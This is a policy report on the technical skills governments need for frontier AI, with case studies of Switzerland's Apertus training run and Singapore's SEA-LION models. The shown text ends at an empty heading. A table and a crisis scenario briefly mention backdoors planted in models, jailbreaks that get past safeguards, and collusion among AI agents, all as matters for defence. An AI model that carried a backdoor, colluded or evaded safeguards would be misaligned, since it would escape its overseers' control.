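# Government skills for frontier AI: large-scale model engineering, transferable technical expertise and niche specialisms

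## Three kinds of technical skill and what governments use them for

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A small number of companies make most of them. Government ministries buy the models and build services on them, public institutes test them for dangerous abilities, regulators write rules for the companies, and security agencies prepare for theft or misuse of the models. A few governments have paid for models of their own. All of this work requires technical staff, but most people with the relevant experience work for companies.

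The "AI talent" that policy documents usually say governments lack covers three kinds of technical skill. An engineer may know how to keep a training run going on thousands of chips, while a virologist may be able to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous or only sounds alarming. Neither can easily do the other's job, and much government work needs an ordinary software engineer more than either.

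### How a frontier model comes about

Engineers start by collecting and cleaning enormous amounts of text. They then choose an architecture (the mathematical structure of the model) and begin pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which the model learns from trillions of pieces of text, mainly by predicting what comes next. Training gradually adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learns. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *AI Talent Report* (January 2025) noted that training a single model can cost more than $100 million.

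A newly pretrained model can continue text fluently but is a poor assistant. Post-training shapes its behaviour and skills, for instance through examples of good answers or practice on tasks that software can mark. A team that cannot afford to pretrain a model from scratch can take an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, and continue pretraining it on new data, for example in languages that its developers neglected.

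Evaluation comes next. It is a structured test of what the model can do or how it behaves. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, or only because it had a bad prompt and no tools. Testers therefore put much of their effort into elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and supporting software that bring out the model's full ability. Red-teaming is testing in which the tester attacks the model as an adversary would.

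Deployment means running the finished model on servers, connecting it to other software and watching for faults and abuse. Most government users work with a model only at this stage, sending it text through a company's interface without handling the weights. They can do this well without staff who know how to pretrain a model.

### Where people learn each skill

**Large-scale model engineering** is the skill of training and running very large models on thousands of chips, and people learn it mostly by doing it. For example, an engineer spreads a model across the chips and restores the run after a crash, and a researcher decides the model's size and mix of training data before the expensive run begins. Much of this knowledge stays in people's heads. The Blaze's opinion essay *Just hundreds of people control Earth's future. What do they want?* calls it tacit knowledge and uses Meta's original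 LLaMA paper to show how it moves between companies. By 2025, 11 of the paper's 14 authors had left Meta, and many of them went to the French start-up Mistral.

Such people also choose employers that have large numbers of AI chips. Entrepreneur's *CEO Says He Tried to Hire an AI Researcher from Meta* reports that when GPT-4 was current, Aravind Srinivas, who runs the search company Perplexity, approached a senior researcher and was told to come back when he had 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A government trying to hire such a researcher would need to offer access to a very large computer as well as a salary.

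**Transferable technical expertise** is skill in software, machine learning, statistics, data or security that someone gained elsewhere and can apply to frontier AI after a short adjustment. A software engineer might move from a bank's payment systems to building test environments for AI agents. A statistician from clinical trials might work out how many attempts a test needs to produce a meaningful score. The Council of Economic Advisers counted degrees instead of current jobs because someone with a background in machine learning may be working in finance and could switch. American universities awarded only 205 doctorates labelled "artificial intelligence" in 2022, but another 1,484 in computer science.

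**Niche specialism** is deep knowledge of a narrow field that only some tasks need. Examples are nuclear-weapons physics, used to judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a bomb, and interpretability research, which traces a model's behaviour to structures inside the network. Interpretability is a niche specialism even though it is an AI field, because most government work on AI doesn't need it.

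Some jobs need two kinds of skill. A penetration tester, who breaks into computer systems with the owner's permission, can quickly apply general security skills to AI agents. But to assess whether a model could help an attacker shut down a power station, the tester also needs to know industrial control systems, which takes years in a narrow field.

Large-scale model engineering has no firm boundary either. The Verge (2024) interviewed Naveen Rao, then vice-president for AI at the data company Databricks, who described scaling up a model as "infrastructure talent" rather than AI talent. If he is right, people who have run other very large computing systems could learn a fair part of the work, though they would still need a big training run to learn on. The three-way division is provisional, but it is useful because it shows where a government would have to look for each kind of skill. Published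 typologies divide the workforce differently because they were designed to answer other questions.

### Two published typologies

In *Building AI Surge Capacity* (November 2025), LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, asked which experts the US government would have to call in if an AI system played a decisive part in a national security crisis. Surge capacity is the ability to bring outside experts into government within days or weeks. LawAI sorts the experts into eight categories by function. The right-hand column below relates these categories to the three kinds of skill, and is this report's interpretation, not LawAI's.

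| LawAI's category | Some of the competencies it covers | Nearest kind of skill |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Alignment theory, interpretability, safe training methods | Niche specialism; some large-scale model engineering for the training methods |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Capability tests, attack tools, tracing harmful output to its cause | Transferable technical expertise; niche specialism for the tracing |
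| Multi-agent interactions and safety | Diagnosing collusion and feedback spirals among AI agents | Niche specialism |
| Engineering and hardware implementation and monitoring | Live monitoring, rollback, shutdown at chip level | Large-scale model engineering and transferable technical expertise |
| Adversarial machine-learning defence | Removing backdoors and poisoned data, safe fine-tuning | Niche specialism |
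| Application-layer security and abuse prevention | Resisting jailbreaks, limiting abuse, securing interfaces | Transferable technical expertise |
| Data integrity and forensics | Detecting contamination, tracing the origin of datasets | Transferable technical expertise |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Checking controls against standards, writing safety cases | Transferable technical expertise |

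A backdoor is a hidden trigger planted in a model, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards. The appendix to LawAI's report has a ninth row, security engineering, which the main text leaves out. It covers storing weights securely and hardening data centres, and most of it is transferable too.

None of the experts in this typology pretrain models. The one category that relies heavily on large-scale engineering concerns models already in service, which makes sense because no crisis in the report requires the government to train a model. The typology deliberately excludes biologists, nuclear experts and conventional cyber specialists, whom LawAI treats as colleagues the AI experts would join in a mixed team. The officials and practitioners it interviewed said that people with world-class expertise in both AI and a second field are extremely rare, and that specialists from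 two fields take longer to develop a common technical language than a crisis is likely to last.

In April 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) defined AI development jobs as roles that directly contribute to the technical development of AI systems. It wanted to count the people who build AI separately from two larger groups: people who use AI tools in other jobs and people whose work AI may change. The definition includes a project manager on a technical AI team but not a cloud database administrator.

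Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, used the definition to estimate the size of that workforce. Experts labelled job postings by asking whether the role contributes directly to developing an AI system and whether it requires technical AI knowledge. A clear yes on contribution was enough, even if the job needed no technical AI knowledge, so a project manager can qualify. A "maybe" on contribution counted only with a clear yes on knowledge. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita then trained a classifier on labels of this kind, ran it on US postings from 2010 to early 2026, and estimated that about 519,000 people in the United States held AI development jobs in March 2026, or 0.3 per cent of the employed workforce. CSET's older method, which counted whole occupations, gives nearly 28 million.

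The new figure is far more useful, but it assumes that AI jobs make up the same share of an occupation's current workers as of its job postings, and nobody has tested this directly for AI roles. It counts people who build AI-enabled applications as well as those who build models, so most of the 519,000 may never have worked on a large training run. It also arguably excludes civil servants who test finished models for dangerous abilities, because they don't develop anything.

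### Which tasks need which skills

Government work on frontier AI consists of a few tasks. Building a model has two rows in the table because training one from scratch and adapting an existing one have very different requirements.

| Task | Large-scale model engineering | Transferable technical expertise | Niche specialism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models | Occasionally, to judge a developer's account of its training | Main need: test software, statistics, elicitation | Essential for tests in biology, nuclear weapons or advanced cyber operations |
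| Buying and deploying models | Rarely | Main need: software, data, security | Some knowledge of the service's own field |
| Training a model from nothing | Essential | Essential for data and software | Some, such as linguistics |
| Adapting an existing model | Some, depending on size | Main need | Often, for language and culture |
| Writing and enforcing rules | Some, for thresholds and for reading companies' documents | Main need, alongside law | For particular risks |
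| Responding to crises | Where a large model must keep running, or stop safely | Essential: forensics, testing, security | Depends on the crisis |

*Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) supports the row on rules. It examined policy documents from the European Union, the United States and China and found technical work at each step: informing priorities, turning them into workable rules, and checking compliance. Under the EU's AI Act, for instance, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Choosing that threshold, and noticing when it no longer reflects what models can do, requires someone who understands training.

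Hiring solves only part of the problem. Reuel and colleagues found in 2024 that outsiders had no method for verifying whether a company was training a large model, and that no evaluations existed for many of the risks companies were required to evaluate. Even a regulator with excellent staff would have lacked these tools, so Reuel and colleagues called for research as well as recruitment.

LawAI describes seven hypothetical emergencies and lists the categories of expert each would need. Model evaluation and red-teaming is on all seven lists, and foundational research is on six. LawAI lists only two categories, evaluation and adversarial defence, for the scenario in which hackers steal and publish the weights of a model with strong biological design skills. It lists six for the scenario in which a hostile state has planted a backdoor in an AI system that helps run critical infrastructure,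 partly because the operators cannot simply switch the system off.

These lists are informed guesses, and they are not always consistent. None includes application-layer security, although one scenario begins with a jailbreak and LawAI's own appendix classes jailbreak resistance as application-layer security. The lists' emphasis on evaluation is more convincing, because responders have to find out what a misbehaving or stolen model can do before they can contain it. A government that has built a testing team for routine work therefore already has some of the people it would want in an emergency.

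### Where the people work and what they cost

LawAI concluded from interviews and public documents that the overwhelming majority of American expertise in AI security is outside the federal government. Companies have the most in nearly every category, and the frontier developers alone have hundreds of researchers working on alignment, safety and security. Federally funded research centres such as RAND and MITRE have fewer experts but already hold security clearances. Universities are strong on theory, and non-profit groups such as METR, which evaluates models, and Redwood Research cover subjects that companies may neglect. Inside government, LawAI found small teams at the standards agency NIST, in the defence and intelligence agencies, and at the Department of Energy's national laboratories, where one interviewee thought there was more expertise than people generally realise.

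Nobody has a full list of people with these skills, and Congress's auditors found in 2023 that the Defense Department had trouble identifying its own AI workforce. Classified work generally requires US citizenship, which further shrinks the pool of candidates. The Council of Economic Advisers found that non-citizens earned 59 per cent of the AI-relevant doctorates that American universities awarded in 2022.

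Other countries have plenty of general expertise. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), a study by the European think tank Interface, uses professional profiles from September 2025 to sort people by technical depth into the AI-literate, software and data professionals, and AI researchers and engineers. Singapore has the world's highest density of AI professionals, at 6.94 per 1,000 inhabitants, and Switzerland is among Europe's leaders with 3.25. Germany has over 17,000 AI researchers and engineers. The study leaves out China's domestic workforce for lack of data.

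Evidently few of these people could train a frontier model. The estimate in circulation, "only a couple hundred people in the world", comes from Naveen Rao, an industry figure quoted by The Blaze, and is not based on a published count. In his interview with The Verge, Rao agreed with a looser estimate of under 1,000 researchers. Neither number is reliable enough to support a staffing plan.

Top companies now pay far more than any civil service. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) draws on the company's accounts, which show total staff costs of £258 million for an average of 110 people. Of this, £87 million was salaries and £168 million was shares, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying The Guardian. The average rose from £1.1 million in 2024 and is now 58 times the median for full-time workers in Britain.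 It covers AI researchers, who get the highest packages, as well as sales, marketing and government-affairs staff.

Anthropic's wage bill exceeds $100,000 per employee per month, or $1.2 million a year, according to Hale (2026) in *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. Staff at these companies can also cash out shares before any stock-market listing. Wilson (2026) reported in *AI liquidity* that OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out $14 billion.

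According to reports in July 2025, Meta was offering star researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. This is the most famous pay figure and also the least certain. 宁 (2026) recounts in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, a Chinese commentary on AI pay, that OpenAI's chief executive and an Anthropic co-founder both confirmed that Meta was making big offers, but that a Meta spokesman denied anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of compensation.

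The best explanation of why companies pay so much is that one wrong setting can wreck a run on tens of thousands of chips and waste days of electricity and hardware, so they pay someone who can prevent this according to what they stand to lose. If so, the premium goes to whichever skill is the current bottleneck. A public testing institute has no hundred-million-dollar run to protect, so it has much less reason to pay that premium. But it still has to recruit people who could earn that money elsewhere, and companies hire from the same pool of good general engineers.

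LawAI reports that top frontier researchers receive seven- and even eight-figure annual packages, while federal employees' pay is capped at six figures, and that the gap for technical specialists widens sharply with seniority. Universities struggle to compete too, with the newsletter Sources putting pay at AI companies at more than ten times academic pay, up from two or three times a decade ago. But Interface cites median pay of $131,450 for American software professionals, which a government can afford. Governments have almost no hope of matching salaries for people who run frontier training, while the gap is considerably narrower for much of the transferable expertise in the middle column of the task table.

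Even AI companies struggle to keep researchers. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures 宁 cites. The median researcher at Anthropic had been there for 0.8 years, partly because the company's research staff had grown by about 150 per cent.

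## Switzerland's Apertus: training a large model in public institutions

A government that cannot outbid companies for people with experience of large training runs can let its own people run one, as Switzerland did. In September 2025 the federal universities ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, together with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), released Apertus, a pair of language models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters that they had pretrained from scratch. The team published the training code, data recipes and intermediate versions along with the weights, so outsiders can inspect far more than they can with an ordinary open-weight model.

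According to EPFL's release announcement, Apertus was trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in more than 1,000 languages. About 40 per cent of the data is in languages other than English, including Swiss German and Romansh, which commercial developers have mostly neglected.

CSCS had just opened Alps, a supercomputer with 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips. Its arrival triggered the decision to build Apertus, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments co-written by one of the project's leaders. The Swiss wanted to find out whether a publicly funded machine could handle training a large model, and to show that a developer could respect data owners' wishes without giving up much performance.

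### Six million chip-hours

The 70-billion-parameter model took about 6 million chip-hours to train on up to 4,096 chips, equivalent to about 61 days of continuous running on all of them. At the measured speed of 723 tokens per second per chip, training on 15 trillion tokens would take about 5.8 million chip-hours, which is close to that total. The run lasted roughly three months, partly because some of it used only 2,048 chips.

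Preparation for Apertus began in 2024, pretraining of both models ran from March to early August 2025, and the team then had about a month for post-training, evaluation and release.

CSCS contributed more than 10 million chip-hours to Apertus and related models. The ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities, and the telecoms company Swisscom also helped fund the work. The team did not pay a market price for Alps, so the cost of the computing can only be estimated roughly. Lu and colleagues list training costs for two other models, DeepSeek-V3 and Olmo 3.1, that both work out at about $2 per chip-hour. At that rate, the main Apertus run would have cost around $12 million. Lu and colleagues also cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of its final run, because of the experiments beforehand. The total computing bill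 would then be between $14 million and $48 million, before salaries.

### Preparing the machine

Most scientific supercomputers run many separate jobs for climate modellers, physicists and others. A training run is a single job that occupies thousands of chips for weeks, and one faulty chip can stop the whole job. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes how CSCS adapted a shared machine for such runs.

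CSCS uses software to divide Alps into separate platforms, and its engineers can relabel and reconfigure nodes (units of four chips) to move them between platforms. This let CSCS lend Apertus extra nodes when a deadline approached, and keep the run going slowly when other projects needed most of the machine. The researchers packed their programs and libraries into containers, self-contained software packages that run the same way on every node.

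The training system had nine layers, from the Apertus code at the top down to the machine's network and storage, and many early failures came from mismatches between them. The worst failure prevented jobs from starting. A part of Nvidia's software that translates code into chip instructions at program startup occasionally crashed. The engineers struggled to reproduce the fault in small tests, but with thousands of chips, at least one copy almost always crashed and made the whole job fail. The crashes stopped after they built a container with a newer version of the faulty library.

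Nodes also kept crashing during long jobs because of a bug in the Linux operating system. Programmers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version CSCS had approved for Alps still contained it. Replacing the operating system mid-campaign would have been slow, so the engineers wrote a workaround into Nvidia's driver.

A third fault made jobs run out of memory, on different nodes each time. On a GH200, the ordinary processor and the graphics processor, which does the training, share a memory system. Linux sometimes kept copies of recently used files in the graphics processor's memory and failed to clear them when training needed the space. The engineers cleared these copies before every job and refused any node with less than 90 per cent of its graphics memory free. This helped at the start of a job, but the copies could build up again later. A newer driver eventually solved the problem.

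The researchers had chosen an unusual activation function, a small formula that the model applies inside every layer, and its code would not compile with some container versions. CSCS engineers rewrote the code at a low level and made it about 20 per cent faster. They also shifted electrical power from the chips' memory to their processors, because training depends more on arithmetic than on memory speed.

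### Feeding it data

Before training, software must turn all the text into numbered tokens. This took about 60 node-hours, a tiny fraction of the main run, but it put so much load on the shared storage that other scientists had trouble using it. The finished dataset filled 63 terabytes in about 2,800 large files.

When collecting data, the team wanted to respect the latest versions of robots.txt, the file in which website owners can state that they do not want crawlers to copy their pages. Fetching these files over CSCS's 400-gigabit connection produced so much traffic that internet providers mistook it for an attack. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, unrelated research projects would also have lost access to outside services. CSCS has since changed its procedures and monitoring.

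Once training began, its speed varied for no obvious reason. The main remaining cause was storage. Thousands of processes were reading from hard disks shared with the rest of the centre. The engineers moved the training data to flash storage, which handles many small reads better, and left the large, steady writes on hard disks. Training speed on 2,048 chips became much steadier. Some of the trouble returned when the team moved on to the 8-billion-parameter model. This smaller model processed text faster, so it put more load on storage even though it ran on fewer nodes.

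### Splitting the model and connecting the chips

No single chip can hold everything needed to train a 70-billion-parameter model. A full saved copy of the later version, including the extra numbers the training method keeps for each parameter, takes up about 1.2 terabytes. Engineers must therefore divide both the model and the work across many chips.

Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic within each layer among several chips. These chips must exchange results constantly, so the Apertus team kept each group to the four chips of one node. Pipeline parallelism places successive blocks of layers on different nodes, which pass results from one to the next. Data parallelism runs many copies of this arrangement, each on different text. If a copy had eight pipeline stages, it would occupy 32 chips, and 4,096 chips would hold 128 copies. After each step, the copies combine their gradients, the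 calculated corrections to the parameters, so that they stay identical.

The network therefore matters as much as the chips. Performance fell as the engineers tested these exchanges on more nodes. Together with HPE, the manufacturer of Alps, they found that small control messages were travelling in the same traffic class as ordinary data and getting stuck in congestion. They changed the network software to give these messages the right class, and the fix is now in the public version.

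Sending too many small messages also slowed training. Every exchange has a fixed delay, however little data it carries, so the engineers combined many small gradient exchanges into fewer large ones. They also corrected a fault in Megatron-LM, Nvidia's open training software, that had made gradients grow late in training and could have destabilised the model.

After these changes, the system processed about 723 tokens per second per chip. Its scaling efficiency on 4,096 chips was about 80 per cent, meaning they did as much work as about 3,300 would have done if adding chips caused no losses. This is a good result for an academic centre's first attempt at this scale, though it took months of work and direct help from HPE and Nvidia.

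### Saving progress and recovering from failures

A training run regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model and its training state from which it can restart. Saving too rarely wastes work after a crash, while saving too often slows the run. The Apertus team used a standard rule, the Young–Daly formula, according to which the best interval is roughly

√(2 × time to save a checkpoint × average time between failures).

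For example, if saving takes one minute and something fails every three hours, the formula gives about 19 minutes between saves. The Apertus team saved every 250 steps. At the speed and batch size of its tests on 4,096 chips, that comes to about 24 minutes, so a crash would lose 12 minutes of work on average, or about 800 chip-hours, plus the time to restart.

Training slowed slightly but continued while the system wrote each checkpoint. The scheduler (the software that allocates nodes to jobs) sent each job a signal shortly before its time ran out, so that the job could save and stop cleanly. The next job in the chain then continued the run. A rule also prevented two copies of the same run from operating at once.

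People still had to notice when something went wrong, so CSCS put dashboards on screens around its offices showing training progress and the state of the machine. A sudden slowdown could come from storage, the network, a hot chip or the training code, and Coles and colleagues describe the stress of gathering the right measurements under deadline pressure. The centre has since developed a tool that tests nodes just before a job starts and rejects any that look faulty. Some interruptions had causes outside computing, such as a storm that disrupted the lake-water cooling system.

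Companies have the same problems on a larger scale. When Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model in 2024 on about 16,000 chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to Lu and colleagues, who cite Meta's report. Faults in the graphics chips or their memory caused more than half. At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 4,096 chips would stop about every 12 hours.

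No comparable count exists for the first Apertus run, but there is a partial one for the second version. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists how many separate jobs each phase of training required. The three main phases of the 70-billion-parameter model took 101 jobs over 734 hours on 2,048 chips, so a job lasted about seven hours on average. Some jobs ended because reserved time ran out, not because anything broke. Start-up, saving, loading and stalls before failures reduced effective training speed by about 30 per cent.

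### Who did the work

Xu and colleagues credit about 130 people at eight Swiss institutions with Apertus 1.5. The core team had 23 members, 10 at ETH Zurich and 13 at EPFL. The project's leaders were Martin Jaggi and Antoine Bosselut, both professors at EPFL, and Imanol Schlag, a research scientist at ETH Zurich. More than 90 others contributed, including engineers at CSCS and specialists at the universities of Zurich and Bern. Many of the 130 probably worked on it part-time, so another government could not use that figure to budget for staff.

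The engineering account of the first version has 12 authors from CSCS, three from HPE and one from Nvidia, as well as the university researchers. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report for that version, also thanks Swisscom and the research team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

The division of labour was fairly clear. University researchers chose the architecture, the data and the training recipe, and wrote the scripts that launched the run. CSCS engineers made the machine able to carry it out. Much of what they did, such as finding a driver bug, rearranging storage and tuning a network, was familiar supercomputing work applied to a new kind of job. This supports Naveen Rao's view of scaling as "infrastructure talent", at least for work on the machine. Switzerland started with people who had transferable technical expertise, and they learned large-scale model engineering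 by doing it.

The team could call the manufacturers, which helped because some fixes required changes to HPE's or Nvidia's software. A customer renting a few chips would have had much less chance of getting the companies' engineers to work on those changes.

### Why the skill is hard to buy or teach

Running a large training job takes more than published papers on how language models work and free software such as Megatron-LM. Lu and colleagues point out that many of the most effective training methods are proprietary or poorly documented, so a new team has to rediscover them or hire somebody who knows them.

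Software is a similar problem. A government that has bought chips cannot easily buy ready-made software for training the largest models. Open tools may be adequate for smaller models, but according to Lu and colleagues, they lag well behind companies' internal tools for the largest ones. Lu and colleagues estimate that good infrastructure can double the efficiency of training, in both time and money. Few people can build it, and the work requires experience with large pretraining runs and with the low-level code that controls the chips.

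Engineers can learn only part of this from small experiments, because some faults rarely appear at small scale. During the post-training of Apertus, for example, several copies of the model ran on each node, and each picked a random network port, a numbered address for receiving messages. Occasionally two copies picked the same port and the job failed. In a small test this happened about 0.6 per cent of the time, so an engineer could run the test a hundred times and reasonably conclude that the software worked. If each node has that chance of failing, the probability that at least one of 256 nodes fails is 1 − 0.994^256, or nearly 80 per cent, close to the roughly 78 per cent that Coles and colleagues report.

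Research decisions can fail in the same way. For Apertus 1.5, the team first trained the 8-billion-parameter model with double the earlier learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. This setting had looked better in small experiments, but it did not work in the full run. The run also lacked some of the team's best English text, mathematics and code, because the data was spread across people's personal directories and there was no complete list. The model's performance on text got worse, and the team discarded the run and started again.

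Few people get to learn from such mistakes, because each attempt occupies hundreds or thousands of chips. Much of what they learn is tacit, so a team can lose that knowledge when they leave. Lu and colleagues warn that losing a single lead architect can delay a frontier project by months or even years. They give no example, but the claim is plausible for a small public team whose leading members could earn several times as much elsewhere.

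Still, some of this knowledge can be written down. The Swiss team published its recipes, launch scripts and a long list of bugs, and anyone who updates the software now gets the team's network fix. A second public team would not have to rediscover these faults, but its machine would be different and have faults of its own, which somebody would have to recognise.

### The argument for starting early

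Lu and colleagues use the term "capability debt" for the disadvantage a government builds up by waiting to develop models. They argue that the ability to develop models accumulates through practice, working data pipelines, partnerships and lessons from failure. A country that postpones these may find it harder and more expensive to catch up, even if computing becomes cheaper. They therefore recommend modest early investments, such as small training pilots and national benchmarks, which keep open the option of building later without committing the country to a full training run.

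Apertus 1.5 provides some evidence for this. When training slowed about tenfold after a restart on 256 nodes, the CSCS engineers found the cause sooner because they had seen a similar problem the year before. For larger jobs, they turned on a network setting that HPE had fixed during the first campaign, which prevented another collapse in performance. The node-testing tool also grew out of the first run.

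Lu and colleagues themselves give some reasons to be cautious about the argument. They note that falling training costs and better open models can make it rational to buy now and build in a few years. They also advise governments with limited money or expertise to adapt an existing open model instead, as Singapore's SEA-LION team did after first training its own. Lu and colleagues include several people who have built national models, who know the work first-hand but also have an interest in others valuing it.

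Experience also loses value. Some of what CSCS learned concerns particular driver versions and one manufacturer's network, and will matter less when Alps is replaced. The habits of diagnosis and the working relationship between researchers and engineers should last longer, but only if a government uses them regularly. A team that trains one model and then disperses loses most of the benefit. On balance, the argument is persuasive for countries that expect to need their own models, but fairly weak for a government that mainly wants to test or buy models built by others.

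### What Apertus 1.5 added

The Swiss kept their team going. CSCS (2026) announced Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026 and said regular updates would follow. The new models accept images and sound as well as text, follow instructions more reliably and use software tools better. They can take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before, and can optionally reason at length before answering.

The team continued pretraining the existing models rather than starting from scratch, using about 4 trillion more tokens for the small one and 2 trillion for the large one. To avoid changing the architecture, it converted images and sound into tokens, which the model processes much like text in an unfamiliar language. The recorded training runs used about 2 million chip-hours, out of 9 million allocated to the whole project. Experiments, post-training and unused reservations account for much of the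 difference, so a budget for the final run alone would have been far too small.

On images and sound, the large model is little better than the small one, although it is nine times bigger. Xu and colleagues give two likely reasons. They stopped its training early to free the machine for the next Apertus project, and the learning rate in the original 2025 run had probably been too low. The 2025 run was an engineering success, since the machine carried out the training efficiently, but the low learning rate was probably still affecting the model's performance a year later.

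### How far Apertus is from the frontier

The developers of the strongest commercial models no longer publish their models' size or training data, so a comparison of scale has to rely on older and more open models. The table uses figures that Lu and colleagues collected. Its last column estimates training compute using a common rule of thumb of six operations per active parameter for each training token.

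| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Chips | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 4,096 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | about 16,000 | 38 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion, 37 billion in use for each token | 14.8 trillion | 2,048 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Olmo 3.1 (2025) | 32 billion | 6.1 trillion | 1,024 | 1 × 10^24 |

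Meta used about six times as much computing for Llama 3 in 2024 as the Swiss used for Apertus a year later. By this estimate, Apertus stayed below the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. The gap has grown since then, as companies and governments have announced data centres with around 100,000 chips, some 24 times as many as Apertus used at its peak. The Swiss experience does not show that the same team could keep a training run going on such a machine, where failures would be far more frequent and new kinds of fault would appear.

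DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was among the best open-weight models of its time, needed only about half as much computing as Apertus. It activates only a small part of its parameters for each token, and its developers trained it with less precise, and therefore faster, arithmetic. The Swiss chose a conventional design that uses every parameter for every token. That was probably sensible for a first attempt, but it means they have not yet shown that they can get as much performance out of a given number of chips as the best Chinese laboratories can.

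Apertus 1.5 trails even much smaller open-weight models on some tests. On RULER, which tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text, the large Apertus model scores 45.6 per cent with inputs of about 256,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese model about an eighth of its size, scores 93.6 per cent. The large Apertus model gives false answers to about 60 per cent of short factual questions. On a test of using software tools within a single turn of conversation, it scores 70.1 per cent overall, slightly below Llama 3.3, a model of the same size that Meta released in December 2024.

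The gap to the leading commercial models must be wider still, particularly for long tasks. Those models work as agents that reason, use a tool, look at the result and continue. The released Apertus models cannot combine reasoning mode with tool use, because their post-training examples never included the two together. This limitation comes from post-training, which needs its own data, experiments and experienced staff, so better network engineering would not have removed it.

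Apertus does better where its developers had a particular purpose. The small model follows written instructions more accurately than every model Xu and colleagues compared it with, including open-weight ones. Bilingual judges gave its translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, an average of 77 out of 100, compared with 3.5 for EuroLLM, a European model nearly three times its size. Large companies have little reason to put effort into a language with so few speakers.

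Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said at the July release that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". According to CSCS, the canton of Ticino uses it for an in-house translation service so that sensitive government documents do not have to go to a commercial provider. A government could set up a similar service with someone else's open-weight model and far fewer engineers, but it would know much less about what went into the model.

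## Singapore's SEA-LION: from training a model to adapting one

Singapore trained its own language models from scratch about two years before the Swiss released Apertus, but soon abandoned that approach. Its SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) models come from AI Singapore, a national programme that the National Research Foundation funds and the National University of Singapore hosts. Since version 2, the team has mostly taken models trained by foreign companies and improved their performance in Indonesian, Thai, Tamil, Burmese and other regional languages. Lu and colleagues, who include leaders of both SEA-LION and Apertus, explain each change of approach up to version 4.

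### Small models from scratch

Singapore decided to build SEA-LION in late 2022, around the release of ChatGPT. It mainly wanted people of its own who knew how to train a language model. A secondary worry was that agencies would have to send sensitive material through a foreign company's public interface. Version 1, released in late 2023, was a proof of concept in two sizes, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters.

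The team could have started from Meta's first LLaMA model, but its licence prohibited commercial use, and AI Singapore wanted companies to be able to use its model. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Computer Weekly that anyone using a model built on Llama 2 might face copyright trouble, because Meta had not disclosed where Llama 2's training data came from. His team trained only on non-copyrighted text, although he acknowledged that copyrighted material can improve performance.

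Starting from scratch also let the team make its own tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. AI Singapore's model page, *SEA-LION-v1-7B*, describes a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens tailored to Southeast Asian languages. A tokenizer designed mainly for English tends to break Khmer or Tamil words into many small fragments, so less text fits into the model at once and each sentence takes more computation to process.

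AI Singapore trained the 7-billion-parameter model on 980 billion tokens. According to its *sea-lion-7b*, this took 22 days on 256 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon, or about 135,000 chip-hours. That is far less computing than Apertus used, but the team went through the whole training process once.

### Continuing someone else's pretraining

By the time of version 2, several companies had released good models under licences that allowed commercial use, but these had been trained on too little Khmer, Burmese and Lao, which were a core requirement for SEA-LION. Meanwhile, frontier developers were training ever larger models on more text, and a government team restricted to data it could legally use could not realistically keep up. AI Singapore therefore turned to continued pretraining, first with an 8-billion-parameter model and then, in version 3, with models of up to 70 billion parameters.

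The main danger of continued pretraining is catastrophic forgetting, in which the model loses old abilities as its parameters adapt to new material. To address this in the 8- and 9-billion-parameter models of version 3, Ng, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SEA-LION*, tested different data mixes in small trials of 10 billion tokens each. They settled on 55 per cent regional languages (including Chinese), 25 per cent English and 20 per cent computer code, and used 200 billion tokens in the full runs. The English helped to preserve what the models already knew.

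Even so, continued pretraining made the models worse at following instructions. The team repaired this by training them on 16.8 million examples of instructions and answers, and by merging, which combines the parameters of several related models arithmetically. Larger models from Google and Alibaba generated many of the examples in regional languages.

The two stages used very different amounts of compute. Continued pretraining raised the average score on AI Singapore's own benchmark by 6 points for the Llama-based model and 7 for the Gemma-based one. The first round of instruction training then added 7 to 8 points, and the second added another 9 to 10. Yet all the post-training of the Llama version took only 1,024 chip-hours, compared with roughly 9,200 for its continued pretraining. Post-training evidently needed less compute for each point gained, though it may have worked so well only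 because the model had already learned more of the languages.

### Eighty times fewer chip-hours

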